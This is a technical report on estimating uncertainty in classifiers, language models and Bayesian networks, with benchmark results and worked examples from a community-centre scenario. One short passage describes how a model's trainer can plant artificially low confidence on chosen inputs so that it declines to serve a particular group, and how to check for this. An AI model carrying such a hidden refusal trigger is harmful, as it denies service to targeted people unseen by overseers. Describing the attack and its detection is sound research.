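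This loss still leaves some unjustified evidence. Sensoy and colleagues give the example of a network that treats a large circle as evidence for the digit zero. A six can contain the same circle, but if the training data include few such sixes, reducing the circle's evidence for zero would raise the loss on the zeros more than it would lower the loss on the sixes. They therefore add a penalty for each training picture. To calculate it, they remove the evidence for the correct label and measure how far the remaining distribution is from the uniform one, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

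If the quiet day's correct label is "normal", removing the evidence for that label leaves no evidence, and the penalty is zero. If the correct label is "high", the parameters (28, 1, 1) remain and the penalty is about 4.1, which raises the total loss from 1.8 to 5.9. The penalty's weight starts at zero and reaches its full value after ten passes through the training data. If the penalty had its full weight from the start, the network might settle on "no evidence" for difficult pictures that it could still learn to classify.

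Both the loss and the penalty apply only to training pictures, so neither directly requires the network to output low evidence when shown a flooded entrance. Kaplan and colleagues expect the penalty to help because it reduces evidence where labels conflict, and they argue that such conflicts occur where training data are sparse. But where there are no training pictures, there are no conflicting labels for the penalty to act on. The evidence there depends on how the network extrapolates. If the network uses ReLUs, the evidence can grow with distance from the training data, just as raw scores do.

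### Tests on digits, letters and photographs

Sensoy and colleagues trained LeNet on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and tested it on pictures of the letters A to J. No digit could be the right answer, so an ideal network would spread its probabilities evenly over all ten. The evidential network came much closer to this than an ordinary network and several established methods for estimating uncertainty. It was also nearly as accurate on digits, scoring 99.3 per cent against the ordinary network's 99.4.

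They repeated the test with CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. They trained the networks on dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks and tested them on aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer. The evidential network was again the most uncertain about the unfamiliar categories. It classified 83 per cent of images from the familiar categories correctly, against 76 per cent for the ordinary network.

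The researchers also tested adversarial inputs, which are pictures with small changes calculated to cause errors. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network to see how the answer varies, stayed the most accurate as the changes grew. But it was highly confident in its wrong answers, whereas the evidential network's uncertainty rose as its accuracy fell. The attack was designed only to cause errors, however, and not also to keep the evidence high.

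These results were impressive in 2018, but the comparison between methods had two weaknesses. First, it used entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread, because the other methods had no uncertainty mass. Entropy is high for both conflicting and missing evidence, so the comparison did not show that the network could distinguish the two. Second, the letter test included only unfamiliar pictures, so a network that was uncertain about everything would have done very well on it. Sensoy and colleagues partly addressed this second weakness by showing that accuracy on familiar pictures rose towards 100 per cent as they discarded the most uncertain answers.

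Two years later, members of the same group found a more basic problem. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Classifiers using Generative Models*, Sensoy, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) plotted the 2018 method's confidence on a simple problem with red and green dots. Confidence was low along the boundary between the colours, as it should be, but high far away from all the dots. Of the four test points, the method therefore handled the one between the classes but failed on the distant one.

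The new version generates its own unfamiliar examples. One network compresses each training picture into a short code and learns to rebuild the picture from it. A generator then adds noise to the code. Two more networks compare the noisy codes and the pictures rebuilt from them with real ones. The generator learns to make codes that are hard to distinguish from real codes but produce pictures that are easy to distinguish from real pictures. The generated pictures therefore resemble the training data without belonging to it.

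The classifier learns to separate each class from these generated pictures. Its raw score for a label then approximates the logarithm of the ratio between how common such a picture is in that class and how common it is among the generated ones. The exponential of the score serves as the evidence, so a score of 3 gives evidence of about 20 and a score of −3 gives about 0.05.

This time, the researchers trained on the first five categories of each data set and tested on equal numbers of pictures from those categories and from the other five, which were unfamiliar. They reported the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar picture gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The new version scored 0.965 on digits, almost the same as the best rival's 0.966. On photographs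 it scored 0.775, the highest of the methods compared, but it still ranked more than a fifth of the pairs of familiar and unfamiliar photographs in the wrong order.

DAIS ITA's summary for defence readers says that evidential deep learning detects out-of-distribution samples in many applications. It suggests adding the method to target classification systems so that commanders rely on those systems only when they are reliable. This requires the network's evidence to measure what the network has not learned, and later studies have disputed that it does.

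### Does the evidence measure a lack of knowledge?

One way to measure how much a prediction depends on limited data is to collect the data again and see whether the prediction changes. In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) do this by drawing many training sets of the same size, training an ordinary network on each, and recording the spread of the networks' predictions for a given input. They call this spread the reference distribution and argue that an evidential network's reported distribution should be close to it.

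Their main experiment has one input between 0 and 1 and an outcome that either happens or does not. In the half of the range with training data, the true probability of the outcome varies between 0.5 and 0.9. The researchers drew 100 training sets to estimate the reference distribution and repeated the comparison with 100, 500 and 1,000 examples per set.

Without a penalty, the evidential network's reported spread shrank to almost nothing, because under the loss formula above, more evidence always lowers the loss, even if the training set is tiny. For example, if the quiet day's projected probabilities stay the same and the strength rises from 30 to 300, the variance term falls from about 0.004 to 0.0004. In a longer run, the parameters were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data.

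Some evidential methods have a different problem because they average over the distribution before calculating the loss. Beta(2, 2) and beta(200, 200) both have a mean of one half, so they get the same loss, and training does not favour either. When Jürgens and colleagues trained such a network 40 times on the same data, its parameters varied widely from run to run.

A penalty on evidence stabilises both types, but the reported spread still differed substantially from the reference, especially in the half of the range without data. Changing the penalty's strength did not fix this. Jürgens and colleagues explain that the penalty in effect sets an "uncertainty budget", the total uncertainty for the training examples. This total depends on the strength the designer chooses, so it may not match what the data justify.

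Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out what these networks learn if training succeeds perfectly. For a large family of methods, the target is

$$\alpha_k(x)=1+\frac{1}{\lambda}\,p(k\mid x)$$

where λ is the weight of the penalty and $p(k\mid x)$ is the true probability of label *k* for input *x*. The number of training examples does not appear in this formula. Suppose a certain kind of picture shows normal attendance 80 per cent of the time and high attendance otherwise. With λ = 0.01, the target is (81, 21, 1), which has an uncertainty mass of 0.03. With λ = 0.1, it is (9, 3, 1), and the uncertainty mass is 0.23. These figures are the same after a thousand pictures or a million, whereas the uncertainty mass of an opinion based on counts would fall towards zero.

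Shen and colleagues confirmed this by training several evidential methods on increasing amounts of real data. Accuracy improved, but the reported epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant. The estimate of aleatoric uncertainty also changed with the training setting λ, although the randomness it is meant to measure cannot depend on that setting.

Neither critique exactly matches the 2018 method. Sensoy and colleagues' penalty excludes the evidence for the correct label, while the formulas in both critiques penalise all the evidence. The target above applies to methods with a logarithmic loss. For the squared-error loss, Shen and colleagues prove that a fixed target exists but give no simple formula for it. These differences change the amount of evidence reported, but it still does not grow with the number of examples. Jürgens and colleagues also concede that their reference distribution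 is not the only correct measure of ignorance, because it depends on the choice of network and training method.

A network's evidence is a learned score, so a value of 27 does not mean 27 similar pictures. A display that showed an analyst this score next to the 17 recorded days behind a conclusion about the faction would be mixing it with a real count.

### Why the score can still rank inputs

Detecting unfamiliar pictures only requires that their scores differ from those of familiar ones, whatever the scale. Both critiques give this as the reason evidential methods had done well in earlier tests.

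The raw scores 4 and 1 gave the same 95 per cent confidence as −4 and −7 because softmax divides each exponential by the sum of the exponentials, which removes any difference in overall level. The sums themselves differ greatly, at about 57 and 0.02. If training has pushed scores up for familiar pictures, a high sum is a useful sign of familiarity. Detectors known as energy-based models use this sum, and Shen and colleagues show that many evidential methods are trained in nearly the same way. Those methods use the Dirichlet strength in place of the sum.

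In their experiments, a smaller λ always gave better detection, as expected, since it widens the gap between familiar and unfamiliar pictures. But this makes the strength a poor measure of evidence, because λ = 0.0001 pushes it towards 10,000 for every familiar picture, however few the network was trained on. Jürgens and colleagues suggest that the scores may reflect how densely the training data cover the network's internal features, but say this needs more research.

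A ranking still needs a threshold before it can trigger a warning. Testing a threshold on familiar pictures can show how often it would cause false alarms, but not how many unfamiliar pictures it would miss.

Shen and colleagues recommend restoring the variation between models that evidential methods leave out. Their method trains several networks on random subsets of the data, then trains a single evidential network to reproduce the spread of their answers. The reported uncertainty falls as the amount of data grows, and the method was among the best at detecting unfamiliar pictures. Training takes more computation, but the finished system needs only one network, which suits units with little computing power.

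### Ensembles and the 2026 benchmark

A deep ensemble is a simpler way to use variation between models. It is a set of networks with the same design, each trained from a different random starting point. The networks tend to agree on pictures like the training data, but training does little to make them agree on other pictures. The usual measure of epistemic uncertainty is the entropy of their average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions.

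For example, if two networks each give "normal" and "high" 50 per cent, the entropy of their average prediction and the average of their individual entropies are both one bit, so the difference is zero. Both predictions indicate that the picture is ambiguous. If one network gives "normal" 90 per cent and the other gives it 10 per cent, the average prediction is still 50 per cent for each label, with an entropy of one bit, but each network's own entropy is only 0.47 bits. The remaining 0.53 bits come from the disagreement between their predictions.

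*probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, November 2026) presents a software package for uncertainty methods and a large comparison of them. The main test used ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories of photograph, and ResNet50, a much larger network than LeNet. The researchers started from a network already trained on ImageNet and trained it further with each method, repeating this three times. They then measured how well each method's epistemic uncertainty separated ImageNet pictures from unfamiliar ones.

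The unfamiliar pictures came from four other data sets. Two, SSB-hard and NINCO, are "near" because their pictures resemble ImageNet's. The other two, iNaturalist (photographs of plants and animals) and Textures (close-ups of surfaces), are "far". The table gives the average AUROC for each pair. Its last column comes from a separate test on ordinary ImageNet pictures, in which each method discarded its most uncertain answers. It shows the accuracy of the remaining answers, averaged over all possible shares of discarded answers.

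| Method | Near | Far | Accuracy after discarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.927 |
| Evidential deep learning (2018) | 0.735 | 0.743 | 0.907 |
| PostNet | 0.547 | 0.564 | 0.879 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.935 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.930 |
| Deep deterministic uncertainty | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.928 |

The 2018 method did worse than the ordinary network in every column. On far pictures, it ranked 19th of 24 entries, and PostNet ranked last. The credal wrapper, which scored highest there, is also built on an ensemble, but uses the range of probabilities across the networks.

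PostNet's result is striking because its design seems to address the critics' objections. It multiplies the number of training examples in each class by an estimate of how common the new picture's features are in that class, so its evidence should increase with more training data and decrease for pictures unlike those data. The weak point is this density estimate. Shen and colleagues had already found that methods of this kind can fail even with a moderate number of features, because the density is so hard to learn.

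The differences were smaller on CIFAR-10, where the 2018 method scored 0.890 on far pictures, the ordinary network 0.912 and the deep ensemble 0.928. The 2018 method's score varied by about 0.02 between runs, so its gap to the ordinary network is within the noise. But these results don't show the large advantage over ensembles that it had in the original experiments. The two studies used different networks, data and measures, and it isn't clear which of these explains the change.

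Hofman and colleagues also found that the choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of method. When they replaced the ensemble's entropy-based measure with one that counts disagreement only when the networks prefer different labels, the ensemble's average on far pictures fell from 0.82 to 0.76, below the ordinary network's. The networks were the same in both cases, so an analyst who knows only that a system "uses an ensemble" cannot tell how well its warnings work.

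Another test is closer to an analyst's decision about where to collect more information. Each method started with 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 pictures and, over nine rounds, chose the next 1,000 to have labelled. Average accuracy was 84 per cent for the deep ensemble and 62 per cent for the 2018 method. An ordinary network given randomly chosen pictures reached 79 per cent. Part of the gap may come from how well each method learns from few labels, but the 2018 method's uncertainty was a poor guide to which pictures to label.

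Hofman and colleagues recommend deep ensembles to anyone who needs good results across several tasks, but an ensemble of five networks takes about five times the computation of one, which is a burden for a unit in the field. For such users they suggest deep deterministic uncertainty, which uses a single network and checks how typical a picture's internal features are of the training data. Some caution seems warranted, because in the table this method beat the ordinary network on far pictures but did much worse on near ones. A new kind of crowd at a familiar building is a near case.

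Even the best methods are far from reliable. The deep ensemble scored 0.820, which means it gave the unfamiliar picture the lower uncertainty in 18 per cent of pairs. The table also weakens one of DAIS ITA's arguments for the evidential method, that accuracy rises when a system defers its most uncertain answers. An ordinary network's accuracy rises too, and in this benchmark it stayed higher than the evidential method's.

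### Language models and declining to answer

A language model answers in sentences, so it has no short list of labels to spread the evidence over. Semantic entropy, which Hofman and colleagues include in their package, is instead calculated by asking the model the same question several times. A second model groups the answers that mean the same thing, and the uncertainty score is the entropy of the groups. The score is one bit if 20 answers split evenly between two meanings, and about 0.29 bits if 19 agree and one differs.

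The score measures total uncertainty. Even a well-informed model can give varied answers to an ambiguous question, so the package also includes a technique that separates ambiguity from lack of knowledge by clarifying the question in different ways. More seriously, a model that gives the same false answer 20 times gets an uncertainty score of zero. Consistent answers about an event unlike anything in the training data therefore give an analyst little assurance that the model is correct.

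Hofman and colleagues measured only speed in their language model experiment. Using Gemma 4 E2B, a small model from Google, on one powerful graphics card, they cut the time to generate 20 answers from 66 seconds to 10, and the time to group them from 1.66 seconds to 0.11. The speedup makes the method more practical, but the experiment does not show whether high scores coincide with wrong answers. A model's written statement that it is "fairly sure" also needs to be checked against its errors, because the statement is generated text like the rest of the answer.

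A system can also use a low confidence score to decline to answer. Rabanser (2025) studied this for classifiers and numerical forecasts in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, and showed why good calibration is not enough. Suppose a system gives a correct answer 60 per cent confidence and a wrong one 80 per cent. Recalibration might lower these to 50 and 70 per cent, which could bring them closer to the system's average accuracy. But their order would not change, so a system that declines its least confident answer would still withhold the correct one and give the wrong one. The same applies to a language model's confidence, whether it is measured by semantic entropy or stated by the model.

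Rabanser also shows that people can abuse a model's option to decline. Whoever trains the model can make it give artificially low confidence on chosen inputs, and so refuse service to a particular group, while its accuracy stays high. One defence is to check whether the model is usually right on those inputs despite its low confidence. This check needs labelled examples of the relevant kind, which may not exist for unprecedented events.

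## How a Bayesian network carries uncertainty from sparse data to its answers

A subjective Bayesian network, also called an uncertain or second-order Bayesian network, keeps an opinion in every row of its conditional probability tables, where an ordinary network keeps fixed probabilities. Each opinion reflects how much evidence there is for its row. The analyst at the community centre wants to know whether the faction is friendly today, which depends on more than one row. The answer combines the faction's usual disposition, its attendance on friendly days and its attendance on hostile days, for which the force has 100, 10 and 90 days of records respectively. The network therefore has to learn a distribution for each row and then work out how uncertain the combined answer is.

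### Learning from complete and incomplete records

If every record gives the value of every variable, counting the records gives a Dirichlet distribution for each row, as it did for a single opinion. The count for a row includes only the records that match its combination of values for the variable's parents (the variables with arrows pointing to it). The force's 100 days give three beta distributions.

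| Table entry | Records | Distribution | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly disposition | 10 of 100 days | beta(11, 91) | 0.108 | 0.031 |
| Normal attendance on a friendly day | 8 of 10 days | beta(9, 3) | 0.750 | 0.120 |
| Normal attendance on a hostile day | 9 of 90 days | beta(10, 82) | 0.109 | 0.032 |

Hougen, Kaplan and colleagues (2022) point out in *SOLBP* that rows learned from complete records are statistically independent, so knowing the error in one row does not help predict the error in another. This makes the later calculations much simpler.

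Incomplete records break this independence. Suppose the camera shows normal attendance on a day when the force has no report of the faction's disposition. It was either a typical friendly day or an unusual hostile one. If attendance turns out to be normal on hostile days less often than the force thought, this day was more probably friendly, so the estimate for friendly days must change too.

The standard way to learn from such records is expectation-maximisation. The algorithm starts with rough probabilities and uses them to divide each incomplete record among its possible values. It then re-estimates the tables from the divided records, and repeats both steps until the probabilities almost stop changing. This produces one best value for each probability but no spread. In *Second-Order Learning and Inference using Incomplete Data for Uncertain Bayesian Networks*, Kaplan, Cerutti and colleagues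 estimate the spread for a network of two variables using the Fisher information, which measures how much information the records contain about each probability. Its inverse approximates the variance of each table entry and the covariance of each pair of entries, which measures how much their errors vary together.

Their formulas show that incomplete records can reduce uncertainty considerably or not at all. With the force's 100 complete records, the probability that the faction is friendly on a quiet day has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. Adding unlimited days with known attendance but unknown disposition would leave the error at 12, because those days show how often the centre is quiet but not how often the faction is friendly when it is. Unlimited days with known disposition but unknown attendance would reduce it to about 9 points, and unlimited days of both kinds to about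 7. More crowd counts from the camera would therefore make the force more certain about the faction's disposition on a quiet day only if intelligence reports also established how often the faction is friendly overall.

### Belief propagation

Pearl's 1986 paper, *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks*, gave an efficient way to calculate an ordinary network's answers, called belief propagation, in which each node exchanges messages with its neighbours. A message from parent to child, written π, gives the probability of each value of the parent, given the evidence on the parent's side of the arrow. A message from child to parent, written λ, gives the probability of the evidence on the child's side, given each value of the parent.

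At the community centre, the disposition node starts with π values of 0.108 for "friendly" and 0.892 for "hostile". Once the analyst enters normal attendance, the attendance node sends back a λ message of 0.750 for "friendly" and 0.109 for "hostile". The disposition node multiplies the matching numbers and rescales them:

$$P(\text{friendly}\mid\text{normal})=\frac{0.750\times 0.108}{0.750\times 0.108+0.109\times 0.892}\approx 0.45$$

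This is Bayes' rule again. The earlier answer was 0.47, and the difference comes from the imaginary cases in the uniform priors.

The benefit of messages shows in larger networks. If the faction's disposition also affected the safety of a supply route, the disposition node would pass its new probabilities on in a π message, and the route's node would not need to know where they came from. A node with several parents combines their messages by adding up over every combination of parent values:

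$$\pi(y)=\sum_{x_1,\dots,x_k}\theta_{y\mid x_1,\dots,x_k}\prod_{i=1}^{k}\pi_i(x_i)$$

Here θ is the entry in the conditional probability table. A node with several children multiplies their λ messages together. A node can send a message to one neighbour as soon as it has received messages from all the others. In a network without loops, every message is therefore final after one pass inwards and one pass outwards, and the answers are exact. A loop exists when two different paths connect the same pair of nodes, whichever way the arrows point.

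### Adding variances with the delta method

Ideally, the network would push the full distribution of every table entry through this calculation. Hougen and colleagues note that an exact solution is intractable, so practical methods carry only means and variances. They rely on the delta method, which replaces a curved function by a straight line that touches it at the means. Mathematicians call this a first-order Taylor approximation. If *q* is the answer and the table entries $\theta_i$ are independent, with means $\mu_i$ and variances $\sigma_i^2$, then

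$$q(\theta)\approx q(\mu)+\sum_i \frac{\partial q}{\partial\theta_i}(\theta_i-\mu_i),\qquad \operatorname{Var}(q)\approx\sum_i\left(\frac{\partial q}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2\sigma_i^2$$

The mean of the answer is what an ordinary network would give if its tables held the mean of each entry. The answer also has a variance, which an ordinary network does not provide. Each entry contributes its own variance multiplied by the square of a slope, which measures how much the answer changes when that entry changes.

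For the community centre, let *f* be the probability of a friendly disposition, and let *a* and *b* be the probabilities of normal attendance on friendly and hostile days. The answer and its slopes are

$$q=\frac{af}{D},\quad D=af+b(1-f),\qquad \frac{\partial q}{\partial f}=\frac{ab}{D^2},\quad \frac{\partial q}{\partial a}=\frac{b\,f(1-f)}{D^2},\quad \frac{\partial q}{\partial b}=-\frac{a\,f(1-f)}{D^2}$$

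*D* is the overall probability of normal attendance, about 0.178. The next table puts in the numbers.

| Table entry | Standard deviation | Slope | Contribution to the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *f*, friendly disposition | 0.031 | 2.58 | 0.0062 |
| *a*, normal attendance on a friendly day | 0.120 | 0.33 | 0.0016 |
| *b*, normal attendance on a hostile day | 0.032 | −2.28 | 0.0054 |

The contributions add up to 0.0132, so the answer has a standard deviation of about 0.115. Attendance on friendly days is by far the least certain entry, with only ten records, but it contributes least because the answer changes little when this entry changes.

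The last step turns the mean and variance back into an opinion. The method picks the beta distribution with the same mean and variance, whose Dirichlet strength is

$$s=\frac{P(1-P)}{\operatorname{Var}(q)}-1\approx\frac{0.455\times 0.545}{0.0132}-1\approx 18$$

The opinion that the faction is friendly is therefore about (0.40, 0.49, 0.11). A strength of 18 is close to the 17 quiet days in the records plus two imaginary ones. This correspondence motivates the idea of effective instantiations, the number of training cases that bear on a query.

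With two linked variables, the delta method's approximation can be checked against an exact answer. If the prior spreads evenly over the four combinations of disposition and attendance, the formulas of Kaplan and colleagues give exactly beta(9, 10), which has a standard deviation of 0.112. The delta method with the same prior gives 0.113.

The approximation is less accurate when data are scarce, which is the situation subjective networks are meant for. *General Uncertainty Estimation with Delta Variances* (2025) covers the same method for models in general. Under strong assumptions, it derives an error that shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1.5}$, where *N* is the number of records. The variance shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1}$, so halving the error relative to the variance takes four times as many records.

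Subjective belief propagation applies the delta method to one message at a time. Kaplan and Magdalena Ivanovska developed it first for trees, then for all networks without loops, and Braines and colleagues set out its equations. Every message carries a mean and a Dirichlet strength, and the means follow the same rules as in Pearl's method. By the chain rule, applying the straight-line approximation at each step gives the same variance as applying it once to the whole calculation.

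One correction can understate uncertainty. When the calculated variance is so large that the matching opinion would have a negative belief, the method raises the Dirichlet strength just enough to prevent this. For example, a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.14 imply a strength of 3.6, but the lowest strength without a negative belief is 10, which reduces the standard deviation to 0.09. The correction applies when the projected probability is close to 0 or 1 and there is little evidence, as with rare events.

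### From error bars to networks with loops

The idea of putting error bars on a network's answers predates subjective networks. In 1991, *Investigation of Variances in Belief Networks* argued that an exact algorithm should report each inferred probability with its uncertainty. In 1993, *An Implementation of a Method for Computing the Uncertainty in Inferred Probabilities* used message passing to propagate variances through networks without loops.

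In *Bayesian Error-Bars for Belief Net Inference* (2001), Van Allen, Greiner and Hooper extended error bars to any network structure. They proved that an answer's distribution approaches a normal distribution as records accumulate. Their algorithm only about doubled the computing time per query. To test it, they drew many sets of table entries from the learned distributions, calculated the answer for each set, and counted how many answers fell outside the error bars.

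One test used Alarm, a standard medical network, with 50 records and error bars meant to exclude 10 per cent of the answers. The excluded share differed from 10 per cent by 2.5 points on average, but even perfect error bars would have shown a difference of about 2.4 points because of the limited number of draws. The error bars were less accurate for complicated queries. In random networks of ten variables, some queries were for the joint probability of five variables given the values of the other five. For these, error bars meant to exclude 40 per cent of the answers missed that target by 16 points on average.

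Van Allen and colleagues' method handles one query at a time. Subjective belief propagation is more efficient when an analyst wants an answer for every variable, but it cannot handle loops. Cerutti, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Handling Epistemic and Aleatory Uncertainties in Probabilistic Circuits*, removed this limit by translating the network into a probabilistic circuit, a diagram of the additions and multiplications needed to compute an answer. Circuits can also represent programs that mix logical rules with probabilities.

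A circuit often uses the same quantity twice, which affects the variance. In the formula for the community centre, *af* appears in both the numerator and the denominator. If *af* is too high, both are too high, and the errors partly cancel. Treating the two as independent would give a standard deviation of 0.18 instead of the correct 0.115. Cerutti and colleagues avoid this error by storing the covariance of every pair of nodes in the circuit.

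They compared this with their earlier method, which assumed independence, on a standard problem about friends who influence each other to smoke. With 100 training records, both methods had an average error of 0.035. The earlier method predicted an error of 0.071, about twice the true figure, and the new one predicted 0.036. A simpler alternative is to draw random table entries many times and measure the spread of the answers, but this needed more than 200 draws per query to estimate the evidence behind an answer as well as the circuit did.

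Circuits can grow exponentially with the size of the network. *SOLBP*, short for second-order loopy belief propagation, instead goes back to passing messages, even on networks with loops. It starts with neutral messages and updates all of them in random order, repeating this until the means change by no more than a small threshold. In a loop, a message can return to the node where it started, so the procedure may count the same evidence more than once.

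Hougen and colleagues tested it on networks of three and four variables and on one with 21 variables and several loops. On the large network, it took an average of 0.37 seconds per inference, compared with 1.68 seconds for the second-order circuit method. The two methods gave similar means and variances, though with visible scatter. But the messages may not settle when a network has several loops, and whether they do can depend on the probabilities in the tables as well as on the structure. A field unit relying on this method would need a fallback for cases where the messages don't settle.

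*Belief propagation for networks with loops* (Hack, 2025) addresses a technique that reduces the errors loops cause in ordinary belief propagation. The technique can become too slow to use, even on trees, where it is no more accurate than Pearl's original method.

### Credal and belief-function networks

Two older families of methods also represent imprecise probabilities. A credal network stores an interval for each probability and calculates the lowest and highest answers that the intervals allow. To compare it with their own method, Braines and colleagues converted each opinion into the interval from *b* to *b* + *u*. For the community centre, this gives 0.098 to 0.118 for a friendly disposition, 0.67 to 0.83 for normal attendance on friendly days, and 0.098 to 0.120 for normal attendance on hostile days. The least favourable ends of these intervals give a probability of 0.38 that the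 faction is friendly, and the most favourable ends give 0.53.

This interval corresponds to an opinion with an uncertainty mass of 0.15, compared with 0.11 from the delta method. The credal figure is higher because the credal method allows for all three entries being wrong in the same direction, which is unlikely if their errors are independent. Even so, the credal interval has only about an even chance of containing the true probability, as does the interval for a single opinion.

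A belief-function network distributes belief over sets of values. For attendance on friendly days, it would assign 0.67 to "normal", 0.17 to "high" and 0.17 to "either of the two", then combine such assignments using the rules of Dempster–Shafer theory. *An Application of Evidential Networks to Threat Assessment* describes a military system that takes this approach, using evidence about an enemy platform's intent and capability to estimate how much of a threat it poses.

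In both families, the computation grows exponentially with the number of parents of a node. Subjective belief propagation scales the same way, so speed is not its main advantage over them. Its supporters claim that it gives answers with the right amount of uncertainty.

### Two tests of stated uncertainty

To check this claim, researchers need cases where they know the true probability, such as a simulation in which they choose it themselves. They compare the actual error of the answers with the error that the network predicts. If $P_j$ is the projected probability for answer *j*, $p_j$ the true probability and $\sigma_j^2$ the stated variance, then over *M* answers

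$$\text{actual error}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j}(P_j-p_j)^2},\qquad \text{predicted error}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j}\sigma_j^2}$$

The network is overconfident if its predicted error is lower than its actual error, and too cautious if the predicted error is higher.

The other test uses confidence bounds. For each answer, the researchers find the interval that should contain the true probability with, say, 80 per cent confidence, and count how often it does. They repeat this for every confidence level from 0 to 100 per cent. In a perfect system, the percentage of intervals that contain the true probability always equals the confidence level.

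Both tests average over many answers. A network that gave every answer the same spread might do well on them, but would not help an analyst decide which answers to doubt. Cerutti and colleagues therefore also compared individual answers. They calculated each answer's Dirichlet strength from 10,000 random draws, and the strengths from their circuits followed these reference values almost perfectly.

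They also compared the main approaches on three simulated networks. The table gives the actual and predicted errors for the first, which has nine variables.

| Training records | Error | Subjective network | Credal network | Belief-function network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Actual | 0.151 | 0.163 | 0.154 |
| 10 | Predicted | 0.147 | 0.201 | 0.087 |
| 50 | Actual | 0.082 | 0.083 | 0.085 |
| 50 | Predicted | 0.079 | 0.107 | 0.037 |
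| 100 | Actual | 0.054 | 0.056 | 0.060 |
| 100 | Predicted | 0.057 | 0.077 | 0.026 |

The approaches gave about equally good answers, especially with 50 or more records, but differed in how accurately they estimated their own errors. The credal network overestimated its error by between a quarter and two-fifths, while the belief-function network's estimate was only about half its actual error or less. The subjective network's estimate was within 5 per cent of its actual error. Kaplan's 2018 slides show the same order for another nine-variable network with 50 records.

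These simulations favour the subjective network, however, because the researchers drew the true probabilities from a uniform distribution, the same prior that the network assumes. When the prior matches in this way, Bayes' rule guarantees that the stated confidence is correct on average, apart from approximation error. The results therefore show that the delta method works well, but not that a uniform prior suits the events an analyst studies. If attacks occur on one day in 1,000, the true probabilities cluster near zero, and the guarantee no longer holds.

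Hougen, Kaplan and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertain Bayesian Networks*, used the confidence-bound test to measure the effect of missing values in the training records. They generated 120 records for a network of nine variables with three possible values each, then deleted values at random. The best methods' stated and actual confidence differed on average by less than one percentage point when half of the values remained, and by 5 to 6 points when a tenth remained.

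Gaps that follow a pattern are harder to handle. In a second experiment, 20 records were complete and 100 showed only the variables with no children. The fastest method for large networks gave bounds that were too narrow because it treats the rows as independent. The method based on Fisher information tracks the covariances, so its confidence bounds were accurate, but in the tests with random gaps it took about three times as long when half of the values were missing. Intelligence records probably resemble those in the second experiment, because analysts usually see outward signs such as attendance and seldom the disposition behind them. If so, the faster method would make analysts overconfident.

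### The stock-market tests

Braines and colleagues moved from simulated data to real daily share prices in the paper that also tried out a conversational interface for analysts. Their German data covered 365 days and eight companies, including BMW, Volkswagen and Bayer. Each variable recorded whether a company's share price rose by at least 0.5 per cent that day. Their second data set, from a study of the Istanbul stock exchange, had 536 days of returns for seven international indexes, including those of the United States, Germany and Japan.

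The true probabilities are unknown, so the researchers trained an ordinary Bayesian network on all the days and treated its answers as the truth. They then split the same data into segments of 10 or 30 days and trained a separate subjective network on each segment. For the German data, this produced 36 networks from the 10-day segments and 12 from the 30-day segments. In each test, they set the variables at the edges of the network to every combination of values in turn and compared the subjective network's answers for the remaining variables with those of the ordinary network.

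| Data | Training days | Error | Subjective network | Credal network | Belief-function network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 10 | Actual | 0.124 | 0.198 | 0.176 |
| German | 10 | Predicted | 0.101 | 0.187 | 0.132 |
| German | 30 | Actual | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.075 |
| German | 30 | Predicted | 0.049 | 0.089 | 0.061 |
| Istanbul | 10 | Actual | 0.131 | 0.170 | 0.172 |
| Istanbul | 10 | Predicted | 0.146 | 0.223 | 0.124 |
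| Istanbul | 30 | Actual | 0.088 | 0.089 | 0.104 |
| Istanbul | 30 | Predicted | 0.093 | 0.140 | 0.068 |

The subjective network had the lowest actual error in all four tests, although its lead over the credal network on the Istanbul data with 30 days was negligible. It also predicted its own error most closely in three of them. In the confidence-bound test with 30 days, its stated and actual confidence nearly agreed on both data sets.

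The exception is the German data with 10 days, the smallest share of any data set used for training except Istanbul's 10 days. There the credal network underestimated its error by 6 per cent (0.187 predicted, 0.198 actual) and the subjective network by 19 per cent (0.101 predicted, 0.124 actual). Braines and colleagues nevertheless write that their method consistently predicts its error accurately. An analyst would still do better with the subjective network's answers, because their actual error was more than a third smaller. But the network was overconfident when it had very few records, which is when analysts most need its warnings.

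The reason is unclear. Neighbouring trading days tend to resemble each other, so ten of them may hold less information than ten independent records. But that should also have made the 30-day networks overconfident, and it did not. The correction that raises the Dirichlet strength may have contributed, because it applies when evidence is scarce.

### What the reference network leaves untested

The reference network's data included the days used to train the networks under test, which brings its answers slightly closer to theirs. For a simple proportion estimated from independent days, this overlap lowers the measured error by about 1 per cent with 10 training days out of 365, and by about 4 per cent with 30.

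The shared structure is a bigger problem. A standard algorithm, K2, was used in place of a subject expert to choose the arrows for both the reference network and the subjective networks. The structure could not contain loops, because subjective belief propagation could not handle them. If the prices of all eight companies respond directly to the same news, no such structure describes them well, and all the networks are wrong in the same way. The comparison cannot reveal this error, because it only measures how closely a network trained on few days matches one trained on many. Checking the answers against price movements on days outside the training segment would have tested the structure as well.

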